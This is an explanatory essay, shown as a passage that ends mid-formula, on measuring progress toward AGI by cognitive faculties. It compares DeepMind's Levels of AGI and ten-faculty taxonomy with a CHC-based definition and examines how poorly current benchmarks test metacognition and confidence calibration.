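# Measuring progress toward general intelligence by cognitive faculties, and the gaps in tests of metacognition

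## What is being measured, and the terms used

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks, unlike a program built for one job such as chess or translation. Researchers disagree about which tasks count and which people to compare against, so they also disagree about how far today's systems have come. Several groups now try to settle this by measurement, using the idea from psychology that the mind has broad abilities, or cognitive faculties, such as memory and reasoning. They propose to test AI systems on each faculty and compare the results with those of a sample of people. One of these faculties is metacognition, which covers knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.

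Researchers have practical reasons to measure progress toward AGI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind note in *Position: Levels of AGI* that leading AI companies name AGI as their goal, that forecasts about jobs and military power depend on it, and that some researchers treat it as the point where extreme risks begin. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), also at DeepMind, argue in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that without a measure, people both underestimate and overhype current tools, and policymakers have little to base rules on. They propose dividing general intelligence into ten faculties. In the public announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) list metacognition among the five faculties with the worst shortage of tests.

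### Where the term comes from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He applied it to systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace a person in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". He expected such machines to run mines and factories, fly aircraft and plan battles, and he feared a war machine that would act without delay and never resist an order. He defined them by the work they could do, whether or not they were conscious. Burnell and colleagues quote this definition without the words "industrial or military", which removes its original context.

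The term spread by another route. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it too provocative because narrow programs are real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, give 2001. Goertzel says in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that he learned of Gubrud's paper only afterwards.

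Goertzel never thought "artificial general intelligence" was a perfect name. He liked its echo of the g factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But he also wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, and that outside abstract mathematics nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence means. The book's definition, which Burnell and colleagues reproduce, requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", along with the ability to solve varied problems and to learn to solve new ones. So something close to metacognition was part of the meaning of AGI early on.

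### Why one score is not enough

The mark on a hard exam is a simple but poor measure of progress, because AI systems do not improve evenly. Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could be superhuman at some tasks while struggling with others that seem basic. Researchers now call such a profile jagged. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. In that study, how hard a task looked to people did not predict whether AI could take it over.

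Morris, Altman and colleagues illustrate the point with the scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. For each test they subtract the human average μ from the model's score x and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread. The result, z = (x − μ)/σ, is the number of standard deviations the model is above or below the human average. On AIME the model scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24 (σ = 3.5), so z = 1.99, which is better than roughly 97% of the human group if scores follow a bell curve. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% (σ = 22.8%), so z = −1.02, which is in about the lowest sixth of the human group.

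Averaging the two gives 0.49, about half a standard deviation above the human mean, but this describes neither result. A user who knew only the average would give the model visual puzzles, most of which it fails.

Morris, Altman and colleagues also compute a jaggedness index, the standard deviation of a system's z-scores across tasks. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores; for Gemini 2.5 Pro it is 1.50. People are uneven across tasks too, so the index measures unevenness relative to the human pattern. A system that is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below, scores 0 and counts as smooth.

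Tests also become less informative as models improve. ARC-AGI-1 had exposed a clear weakness in Gemini 3 Pro's predecessor, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 75%, above the human average. Its AIME score rose to 14.25, or z = 2.29, close to the z = 2.50 of a perfect score. The jaggedness index fell to 0.91, which Morris, Altman and colleagues interpret as Gemini becoming smoother. Some of that drop may come from the ceiling on the AIME, since a model near the maximum score has little room to improve. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, had become uninformative earlier. Morris and colleagues wrote in 2023 that language models already passed some versions of it, and concluded that passing was not enough to show AGI.

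### Levels of AGI

In DeepMind's 2023 paper, Morris and colleagues tried to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a scale. They reviewed nine earlier definitions and found something missing in most of them. For example, OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work", which may leave out abilities without a clear price, such as emotional intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that the language models then available already were AGI because they could attempt almost any subject. Morris and colleagues replied that a system that can attempt mathematics but is not reliably right has breadth without enough depth.

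So they graded performance and generality separately. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it does that well.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow system placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based language program |
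| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker |
| 4, Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays Go |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

The same rows apply to general systems. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI" because they were Competent at a few things, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, report the same rating for systems from about 2024. Both ratings are now old, and updating them is a matter of judgment because the scale came without a test.

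Morris and colleagues deliberately left out the test because they thought the work too complex for one paper and wanted other organizations and disciplines involved. Their paper therefore doesn't settle which tasks make up generality or how many of them a system has to pass. They define a level by performance on "most" tasks, but they expect the pass mark to be "a very high percentage", though probably below 100. A system with uneven abilities could easily meet the first standard and fail the second.

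According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scale classes generality only as "narrow" or "general", and they propose five grades of breadth instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways to define AGI, credits the scale with treating generality as an explicit dimension but finds that the step from percentiles to levels needs more specification. It adds that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks, and that those decisions remain tied to DeepMind. This last problem seems to me the most serious, because DeepMind also builds some of the systems on the scale.

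### The vocabulary of testing

Grading a system on any such scale requires benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that let people compare systems. The AIME 2025 math exam, for example, becomes a benchmark when researchers give it to models.

A human baseline is the distribution of scores that a defined group of people gets on the same tasks, under the same conditions, as the system being tested. On ARC-AGI-1, the human average is 64.2%, with a spread of 22.8 points. The choice of group can change the result considerably. Morris, Altman and colleagues compare the AIME score with an expert group and the ARC-AGI-1 score with people in general, so the 1.99 and the −1.02 above do not refer to the same population. From the Competent level upward, the Levels scale compares systems with skilled adults, which for English writing means only people who are literate and fluent in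 English. To keep conditions the same, Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to get the same instructions, answer format and tools.

Contamination happens when test items or their solutions get into a system's training data. If an exam's answers are online before a company trains its model, the model may recall a solution that it could not have worked out. The usual defense is a held-out test, whose items stay private, but Burnell and colleagues observe that many of the good benchmarks now in use are fully public. Outsiders cannot inspect private items to judge their quality, which is one reason to support Burnell and colleagues' call for an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results.

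Keeping a test secret does not improve its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is named after. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a memory test on historical events. If the system can search the internet during the test, its score measures how well it searches much more than what it remembers. Morris and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that psychological tests made for people may lack construct validity when given to computers, and this warning is relevant to any plan to borrow faculties from human psychology.

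### Metacognition

Suppose a student has an exam tomorrow and has read a chapter twice. To decide whether to read it again, she must judge how well she remembers it, perhaps by closing the book and trying to recall the argument. She then acts on that judgment.

In a classic definition, published in *American Psychologist* in 1979, John Flavell described metacognition as knowledge and cognition about cognitive phenomena, meaning what people know about thinking and how they think about it. In a 1990 chapter on metamemory (knowledge of one's own memory), Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens distinguished an object level, where ordinary mental work such as reading and remembering happens, from a meta level, which contains a representation of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. Control is the flow in the other direction, which changes the mental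 work. For example, a student who tries to recall a chapter and finds gaps is monitoring, and her decision to reread it is control.

Monitoring and control can fail separately. A student who knows she has not learned a chapter but goes to bed anyway has failed at control. Another student may study all evening on pages he already knows because he misjudged which ones those were, which is a failure of monitoring. A test of metacognition therefore has to check both, because accurate judgments about one's own answers do not show that those judgments change anything.

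Burnell and colleagues keep monitoring and control and add a third part, metacognitive knowledge, for which they cite Flavell. It covers what a system knows in general about its own abilities, limits, memory and habits, as when a person knows that she is bad with names. They concede that it could count as a special case of knowledge about the world. In their account, monitoring includes estimating the chance that an answer is right and noticing errors, while control includes correcting errors and choosing how to study. Their example of choosing how to study is to stop working on well-learned material and move on to what is not yet learned.

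The Levels paper had loosely made metacognition a condition of generality three years earlier. Morris and colleagues call metacognitive capabilities "key prerequisites" for generality, but treat physical abilities as helpful rather than required. Their description of a general system includes "metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". In discussing testing, however, they list as an open question whether a system must always pass certain tasks, such as metacognitive ones. An evaluator could therefore cite the paper either to rate a system as general without testing its metacognition or to refuse to do so.

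Morris and colleagues also use "metacognition" more broadly than Nelson and Narens did. Their examples are learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help, and theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. By 2026, Burnell and colleagues had made learning a separate faculty and moved theory of mind to social cognition. Knowing when to ask for help best fits Nelson and Narens's narrower sense. Morris and colleagues tie it to awareness of one's own limits and to calibration, which they describe as anticipating how well one will do on a task and judging afterwards how well one did.

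Both papers judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it. That is convenient for most faculties, but metacognition is by definition an internal process. A model that gives an answer 90% confidence may be using an internal signal about that answer, or it may have learned from its training text which kinds of question are often answered wrongly. The confidence figure alone does not show which. Psychologists face a milder form of this problem because they cannot directly check people's reports about their own minds.

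## Dividing general intelligence into faculties

Measuring general intelligence one faculty at a time first requires a list of faculties. Two detailed lists came out within half a year of each other. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its list on the theory of human abilities behind most modern IQ tests. Burnell and colleagues compiled DeepMind's list from research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Both lists have ten entries, but only DeepMind's has an entry for metacognition.

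### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues divide human cognition into ten faculties. They treat eight as building blocks and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, as composites, in which a person uses several of the eight at once. They list narrower abilities under each faculty.

| Faculty | What it covers | Example of a narrower ability |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | taking in and processing sensory information | telling apart two people who speak at the same time |
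| Generation | producing text, speech, movements or computer actions | controlling the pitch, stress and rhythm of speech |
| Attention | focusing on particular things one perceives, thinks or has to do | staying focused on relevant information over time |
| Learning | acquiring knowledge or skills through experience, study or instruction | learning a skill by watching someone else |
| Memory | storing and retrieving information over time | remembering to buy milk on arriving at the store |
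| Reasoning | drawing valid conclusions by logical principles | finding the likeliest explanation for some observations |
| Metacognition | knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive processes | noticing one's own errors |
| Executive functions | supporting behavior directed at a goal | holding back a habitual response |
| Problem solving (composite) | finding effective solutions to problems in a particular domain | spotting a pattern and applying it to an unfamiliar problem |
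| Social cognition (composite) | interpreting social information and responding appropriately | negotiating with someone whose goals conflict with one's own |

Problem solving is an example of a composite faculty. In their account, a person solving a problem has to understand it, recall what she knows about it, break it into sub-goals, and plan and carry out a series of actions. Those steps use perception, memory, executive functions, reasoning and generation. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a low problem-solving score which step went wrong, and the separate scores for the basic faculties are supposed to help with that.

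Burnell and colleagues count only what a system can do, not how it does it. They drop psychologists' usual division of human memory into short-term and long-term because it describes mechanisms of the human brain. They ask only how much a system can remember, for how long and how accurately. A model that keeps notes in a file and a model that stores new facts in its own weights could therefore earn the same memory score.

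The rule also lets Burnell and colleagues include an ability that people don't have. People read text by sight, or by touch in braille, but language models receive it directly as chunks of characters called tokens. They count this as a separate kind of perception and say an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

They don't follow the rule everywhere. Under reasoning, they write that automatic pattern matching would typically not count. But two systems can reach the same valid conclusion, and telling whether one of them only matched patterns requires looking at how it got there. Under generation, they list the production of internal thoughts, and concede that these may be impossible to evaluate.

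Some of the boundaries between faculties are also matters of convention. Learning and memory are hard to separate in a test, so Burnell and colleagues distinguish them by how they fail. A system fails at learning if it recalls old facts but cannot take in a new one, and at memory if it takes in the new fact but later loses it. Another team could probably classify working memory, selective attention and metacognitive control differently without contradicting any experiment. Burnell and colleagues class working memory, the ability to manipulate information in one's head, as an executive function despite its name, because it draws on attention and sometimes reasoning as well. They put selective attention under attention and metacognitive control under metacognition, though they note that researchers sometimes class both as executive functions.

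Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave speed, propensities and creativity off the list. They want evaluators to measure speed on every kind of task, but don't count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They treat propensities, such as a willingness to take risks, separately because these concern what a system tends to do, not what it can do. Creativity is left out because judges disagree about which new ideas are good, but they expect the list to capture it indirectly through cognitive flexibility, knowledge of the world and problem solving.

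They hypothesize that the ten faculties cover everything a system needs to be both highly general and highly capable, and that a system with a serious weakness in any one of them will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. The support so far is theoretical. For example, a system that cannot plan should struggle with long, multi-step tasks. They say that empirical work still has to demonstrate the link between each faculty and practical performance.

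### Where CHC theory comes from

Hendrycks and colleagues started from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Its method, factor analysis, goes back to Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a single general ability, the g factor. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Spearman believed that everyone has a relatively fixed amount of g and uses it in virtually every cognitive task. Researchers cannot observe g directly, so they use factor analysis to infer it from the correlations between test scores.

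Suppose 1,000 people take 20 different tests. A researcher first calculates how strongly each pair of tests correlates, which gives 190 correlations. She then looks for a much smaller number of hidden variables, or factors, that could have produced them. In the simplest case there is one factor, and a person's standardized score on a test is

x = λg + e

Here g is the person's standing on the factor, the loading λ measures how strongly the test depends on the factor, and e is everything specific to that test, including luck. If the e terms of different tests are unrelated, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. For example, a vocabulary test with loading 0.8 and an arithmetic test with loading 0.7 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

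This prediction sometimes fails. If a spelling test also has a loading of 0.7, it too should correlate with vocabulary at 0.56. If the actual correlation is 0.75, spelling and vocabulary have something in common beyond g, and the researcher adds a second factor for it. She keeps adding factors until the leftover correlations are negligible. Then she looks at which tests load on each factor and uses her judgment to name it, for example "reading and writing". Because people who are high on one factor also tend to be high on the others, she can run the analysis again on the factors themselves to get a general factor above them.

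CHC theory has this structure. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes three levels, with g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallized knowledge (what one has learned) below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the theory as a synthesis of more than a century of factor analyses and call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. One of them, Kevin McGrew, wrote several of the papers on CHC that they cite. They also refer readers to published criticism of the theory, so its standing among psychologists is less settled than they suggest.

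Factor analysis cannot find an ability that no test in the battery measures. It also cannot find one that everybody has to the same degree, because it works only on differences between people. For example, the ability to recognize a glass in front of you matters a great deal in daily life, but it would not produce a factor among healthy adults.

Burnell and colleagues could draw on other kinds of evidence, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. For example, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported in 1980 that people with amnesia could still learn and retain a skill. This is evidence for separating the learning of skills from the learning of facts, and it doesn't depend on how test scores correlate in the general population. Such research can also justify including metacognition whether or not IQ tests measure it. But there is no way to calculate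 when the list of faculties is complete or where one faculty ends and the next begins. Burnell and colleagues have to use their judgment, and they acknowledge that many debates within cognitive science remain open.

### Ten domains from intelligence tests

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. They divide these abilities into ten domains, each worth a tenth of the total score, and link each domain to one or more broad abilities in CHC. The letters in the table are the codes CHC researchers use.

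| Domain | Related CHC ability | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | comprehension-knowledge (Gc), domain-specific knowledge (Gkn) | name the Big Five personality traits |
| Reading and writing | reading and writing (Grw) | find the typos in a document of several pages |
| Mathematics | quantitative knowledge (Gq) | work out the chance that an airline has overbooked a flight |
| On-the-spot reasoning | fluid reasoning (Gf) | infer the rule behind a grid of shapes |
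| Working memory | working memory capacity (Gwm) | add an item to a short list, then reverse the list |
| Long-term memory storage | long-term storage (Gl) | answer questions about a story after 48 hours of other activity |
| Long-term memory retrieval | retrieval fluency (Gr) | name as many round objects as possible in a minute |
| Visual processing | visual processing (Gv) | notice that an airplane in a picture lacks a wing |
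| Auditory processing | auditory processing (Ga) | decide whether two nonsense words rhyme |
| Speed | processing speed (Gs), reaction and decision speed (Gt) | pick the larger of two numbers as fast as possible |

The list is a modified version of the CHC abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which draws on the same theory to judge how human-like an AI system is, includes smell, touch and bodily movement among the CHC abilities and notes that researchers continually reorganize the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and motor skill because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. They include generating images and videos, although they admit that a person often needs tools to turn a complicated mental image into a picture. They place planning and theory of mind under on-the-spot reasoning.

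Many of the differences from DeepMind's list are in how abilities are grouped. DeepMind treats social ability as its own faculty, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread it over several domains, with empathy under general knowledge, recognizing emotions in faces under vision, and theory of mind under reasoning. Memory accounts for three of their ten domains. Speed is a domain too, so a system that does everything correctly but slowly can lose up to a tenth of the total score. DeepMind's list has no separate faculty for speed.

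The two groups also disagree about workarounds. A language model can seem to remember last week's conversation if its software pastes the whole transcript into the prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call such tricks "capability contortions", and to exclude this one they test long-term storage in a new session with external tools switched off. Burnell and colleagues prefer to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, and to handle the resulting difficulties test by test. They therefore pay less attention to how a system gets its answer, although, of the two lists of faculties, only theirs includes monitoring one's own thinking.

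### Where a question about confidence belongs

Suppose an evaluator asks a model a factual question and then asks how sure it is of its answer. On DeepMind's list, the second question tests what Burnell and colleagues call confidence calibration, which is part of metacognitive monitoring, itself a part of metacognition. The answer to the factual question counts toward a different faculty, such as memory. One exchange can therefore produce two scores, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

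None of the ten CHC-based domains is metacognition, and none of the narrower abilities under them covers stating confidence in an answer. The nearest match is probability, a part of the mathematics domain that Hendrycks and colleagues describe as quantifying uncertainty with numbers from 0 to 1. But their examples are about dice, hospital staff and airline passengers, and a model can compute all of those odds without being able to estimate how often its own answers are wrong.

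The reading tasks come a little closer to testing metacognition. A model has to recognize when a text doesn't contain the answer to a question. To earn the point for long documents, it must also invent details in fewer than 1% of cases on a test from the company Vectara. In a similar working memory task, the model is asked about a figure that is never mentioned in a film it has just watched. These tasks are useful for testing whether a model notices that information is missing from a source, but they don't test whether it can judge its own knowledge.

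One of the storage tasks requires the model to judge its own memory. The tester shows the model several faces with names, lets 48 hours' worth of other experiences pass and then shows it a face. The model must give the name or say that it has never seen the face. Burnell and colleagues would call this judgment metamemory, which is part of metacognition. The CHC-based scheme lists the task as one of several examples for associative memory, and the model's score doesn't show whether it forgot a face or misjudged what it remembered.

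The item most similar to the confidence request tests for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It is worth 4 of the 100 points and belongs to long-term memory retrieval. To pass, a model must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without using search. One sample question asks for Hendrycks's birthday and includes an instruction to answer if the model knows it. A model that recognizes when it doesn't know an answer can say so instead of hallucinating.

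But this item does not distinguish knowing a lot from knowing one's limits. A well-informed model might answer 100 questions, get 96 right and claim 99% confidence in every answer, for an error rate of 4%. A cautious model might answer only 40 of them, get 39 right and decline the other 60, so that it is wrong on 1% of all the questions, or 2.5% of those it answered. Both pass, even though the well-informed model has not shown that it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

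A system could therefore reach 100% on this scheme, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as AGI, even if its stated confidence bore no relation to whether it was right. An evaluator who found good tests for all ten domains could also conclude that nothing was missing, because the scheme has no row for metacognition. Burnell and colleagues name metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition as areas with large gaps in testing. Of these, only learning has a close equivalent among the ten CHC-based domains (long-term memory storage), so a shortage of tests for the other three would be hard to notice.

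Conversely, long-term storage stands out as a weakness in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it. DeepMind's list would split this weakness between the learning and memory faculties, and averaging it with abilities the models do have, such as recalling facts from their training, would partly hide it.

### Whether human divisions fit machines

Both lists describe human abilities, and abilities that are separate in people need not be separate in a language model, which has no evolutionary history and learned mostly from text. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes this objection to using CHC for machines. It argues that human test scores correlate because of shared neural resources, common genetic influences and general processing efficiency, while a model's scores correlate because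 of its training data, its architecture, the wording of prompts and the way it splits text into tokens.

That is plausible, but the paper's argument for it is weak. Its "theorem" only lists the four supposed causes and asserts that they have nothing in common with the human ones. Its other argument is that eight models all answered 50 knowledge questions perfectly, which it says had a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁰ of happening by chance. That figure assumes that each model answered every question by tossing a coin. Models that know the answers will all score 100%, so the result shows that the test was too easy to tell them apart, not that human categories are useless.

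Researchers who use CHC disagree about how much of the human pattern to carry over to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues weight all the domains equally because, although tests of on-the-spot reasoning are good predictors of how people do on other tests, this need not be true of AI. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) instead gives more weight to abilities that load strongly on g in people. Between 60% and 90% of each ability's weight comes from the human data, and the rest comes from arguments about structure, such as the point that a system has to store information before it can retrieve it.

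The objection is partly testable, because researchers can run factor analysis on models instead of people, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Ryan Burnell, who later led the work on DeepMind's taxonomy, did this with Hao and other colleagues in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They believed it was the first study of its kind. They took published scores for 29 language models on 27 tasks and found that the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation in scores. Based on the tasks that loaded on each factor, they named the factors comprehension, reasoning and language modeling, which here means predicting the next word in running text.

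The sample was only 29 language models, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the fit was below the usual standard in social science. Burnell, Hao and colleagues had expected this with so few models, and they found the same three factors when they repeated the work with a Bayesian method that copes better with small samples. The evidence is also weaker than a count of 29 suggests, because 21 of the models came from three companies (OpenAI, Cohere and AI21), often as several sizes of one design.

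Still, the results give the objection some support. The language modeling factor doesn't correspond to any of the ten CHC-based domains, and it behaved differently from the other two factors. Instruction tuning, which is extra training to make a model follow instructions, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modeling (−0.50). So one of the clearest divisions among these models separated reasoning, a listed human ability, from language modeling, which isn't on the human lists.

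Labels from human psychology also failed to predict which tasks would group together. Burnell had labeled each task beforehand with the main ability he thought it tested. He labeled three as domain knowledge: TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives truthful answers; HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a description; and WikiFact, which tests factual knowledge. TruthfulQA grouped with the reasoning tasks and the other two with the comprehension tasks. Two tasks he had labeled as deductive reasoning loaded only 0.40 and 0.28 on the reasoning factor, compared with 0.96 and 0.86 for two mathematics tests.

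Later studies used more models and found fewer factors. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed 591 models on 12 tests matched to CHC abilities. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they found a general factor that loaded heavily on every test and only one other factor, which combined reading and writing with domain-specific knowledge. CHC theory treats reading and writing as one broad ability and domain-specific knowledge as another, so the analysis did not find in models a division that the theory makes in humans.

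*Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found a single factor across eight tests of Danish language and culture. In March 2026, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also found a single factor when it analyzed 156 newer models on 10 widely used benchmarks. This factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

For several reasons, I don't think the evidence shows that language models have a single general ability that makes a list of ten faculties pointless. First, in the 2023 study, larger models did better on all three factors, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.70. Spending more on training produces a model that is better at nearly everything, and this alone would make scores on unrelated abilities rise and fall together across a sample of models. Ilić and Gignac raise a related doubt in their subtitle,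 about whether such results indicate general intelligence or achievement.

Another reason is the choice of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* attributes the single factor it found partly to a fault in current evaluation, that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. Burnell, Hao and colleagues had made the same point about their own tasks, and warned that the results of any factor analysis depend on which tasks go into it. None of their 27 tasks was labelled metacognition, so their analysis cannot show whether metacognition is separate from reasoning in language models.

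Correlations also ignore the average difficulty of each test, which is a more basic problem. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 on a mathematics test and 30, 20 and 10 on visual puzzles. The two tests correlate perfectly, and a factor analysis would find a single ability, yet every model scores 60 points lower on the puzzles. If people find both tests equally easy, a comparison with humans should reveal this gap. When all models completely lack an ability, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 lacked long-term storage, their scores for it don't vary and so produce no factor. Models can therefore have very uneven abilities even when a factor analysis finds only one factor.

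The seriousness of the objection depends on what the list is for. If the goal is to check whether a system can do everything people can do, a list of human abilities is the right checklist, whatever the machine is like inside. But Burnell and colleagues also want tasks that isolate each faculty, so that evaluators can diagnose a model's weaknesses precisely. That assumes each faculty is a distinct ability in the model. If reading ability and domain knowledge are a single ability in a language model, low scores will lead its developers to look for two faults where there is one. The 2023 results suggest that this could happen, though they come from models several generations old.

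Burnell and colleagues anticipate much of this. They think that some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI systems, and that AI systems probably have cognitive processes that people lack. They mention that AI systems, unlike people, can already perceive with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and generate images directly. They call the taxonomy "very much a starting point" and expect later versions to add what it misses.

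This is a fair reply, but it would be stronger if they had said what results would lead them to merge two faculties, split one or remove one. A reasonable test would be to give many systems several tasks for each faculty and check whether scores on tasks for the same faculty correlate more closely with one another than with scores on tasks for the other nine, after allowing for each system's overall strength. If tests of metacognition failed that check, the case for scoring it separately in machines would be much weaker, even if it remained a useful category for people.

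Burnell and colleagues also reply that the faculties were never meant to be independent. They say the faculties interact, overlap and build on one another, and they cite Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, who explain the general factor in people by this kind of overlap. On that theory, scores on different tests correlate because complex tasks require several abilities at once, so a general factor can appear without a single general ability behind it. Conway also co-wrote the 2023 study of language models, in which the three factors were moderately correlated. If the theory is right, finding one strong factor in 156 models does not count against dividing intelligence into ten faculties.

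But overlap between faculties makes each score harder to interpret. When a model is asked how sure it is of an answer, for example, it has to understand the question before it can judge its answer. If it misreads the question, it may correctly answer a different one and be justifiably confident in that answer. The evaluator will mark the answer wrong and the confidence too high, so the model will lose points for metacognition because of a mistake in reading.

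## Turning test scores into a cognitive profile

To measure a system against a list of faculties, evaluators must choose the tasks, the people to compare it with and a way to combine the results. Burnell and colleagues propose three stages. Evaluators first test the system on every faculty, then give the same tasks to a sample of people, and finally build a cognitive profile showing where the system stands among those people on each faculty. Their paper shows profiles for three invented systems but no real ones.

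### The three stages

In the first stage, evaluators give the system private, independently audited tasks that each isolate one faculty. Burnell and colleagues also want these tasks to vary in format, for example mixing multiple-choice with open questions and text with images, because the quirks of a single format can raise or lower the scores of both people and machines.

The questions also have to vary in difficulty. *a benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why with a test of 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test detects small differences between systems near that level but few differences elsewhere. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a larger range, but its results are noisier because it has few questions at each level. A test that has to locate both the human median and the top 1% therefore needs many questions.

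The second stage is the human baseline. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States). They want to capture the full range of human ability and the knowledge and skills that people usually develop only in adulthood and through schooling. Participants work under the same conditions as the system.

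In the third stage, evaluators calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system that beats 620 of 1,000 people on the attention tasks is at the 62nd percentile for attention.

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles:

- A system below the human median on one or more faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle with some real tasks.
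- A system above the median on all ten can match at least half of the sample on each faculty and will probably do well in many real settings.
- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample on everything tested. Even then, they would want further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

They mention a stronger test, in which the system must match the best score in the sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to calculate. Their caption for the drawing of the third profile still uses the maximum.

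An average can hide a weakness that these profiles show. Suppose a system is at the 90th percentile on nine faculties and the 20th on metacognition. Its average percentile is (9 × 90 + 20) / 10 = 83, but about four in five people are better than it at metacognition, so it fails the test of being above the median on every faculty. A system at the 55th percentile on all ten faculties passes, though its average is only 55. Someone who checks every answer might still prefer the first system, but someone who leaves the system to work alone and needs it to notice its own mistakes has a reason to prefer the second.

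Most people would fail the median test. If scores on each faculty follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten faculties. The other ten people would have "significant cognitive weaknesses" by this definition, although many of them would be ordinary adults who are slightly below average at something. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a system is less general than a typical person. Evaluators could deal with this by also publishing the share of their human sample that passes, since the second stage already gives them the data.

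### Combining the scores on many tasks

To place a system at a percentile on reasoning, evaluators need one reasoning score for the system and one for each person. Burnell and colleagues say the simplest method is to aggregate the results of all the reasoning tasks, for instance by averaging them. But plain accuracy treats all questions equally, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so a question that nearly everyone answers correctly counts as much as one that separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

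Burnell and his co-authors suggest that item response theory could give more robust results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* describes it as psychology's way of telling a person's true ability apart from the difficulty of the test. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that grade students' answers, gives the simplest version, the Rasch model:

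P(correct) = σ(θ − b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

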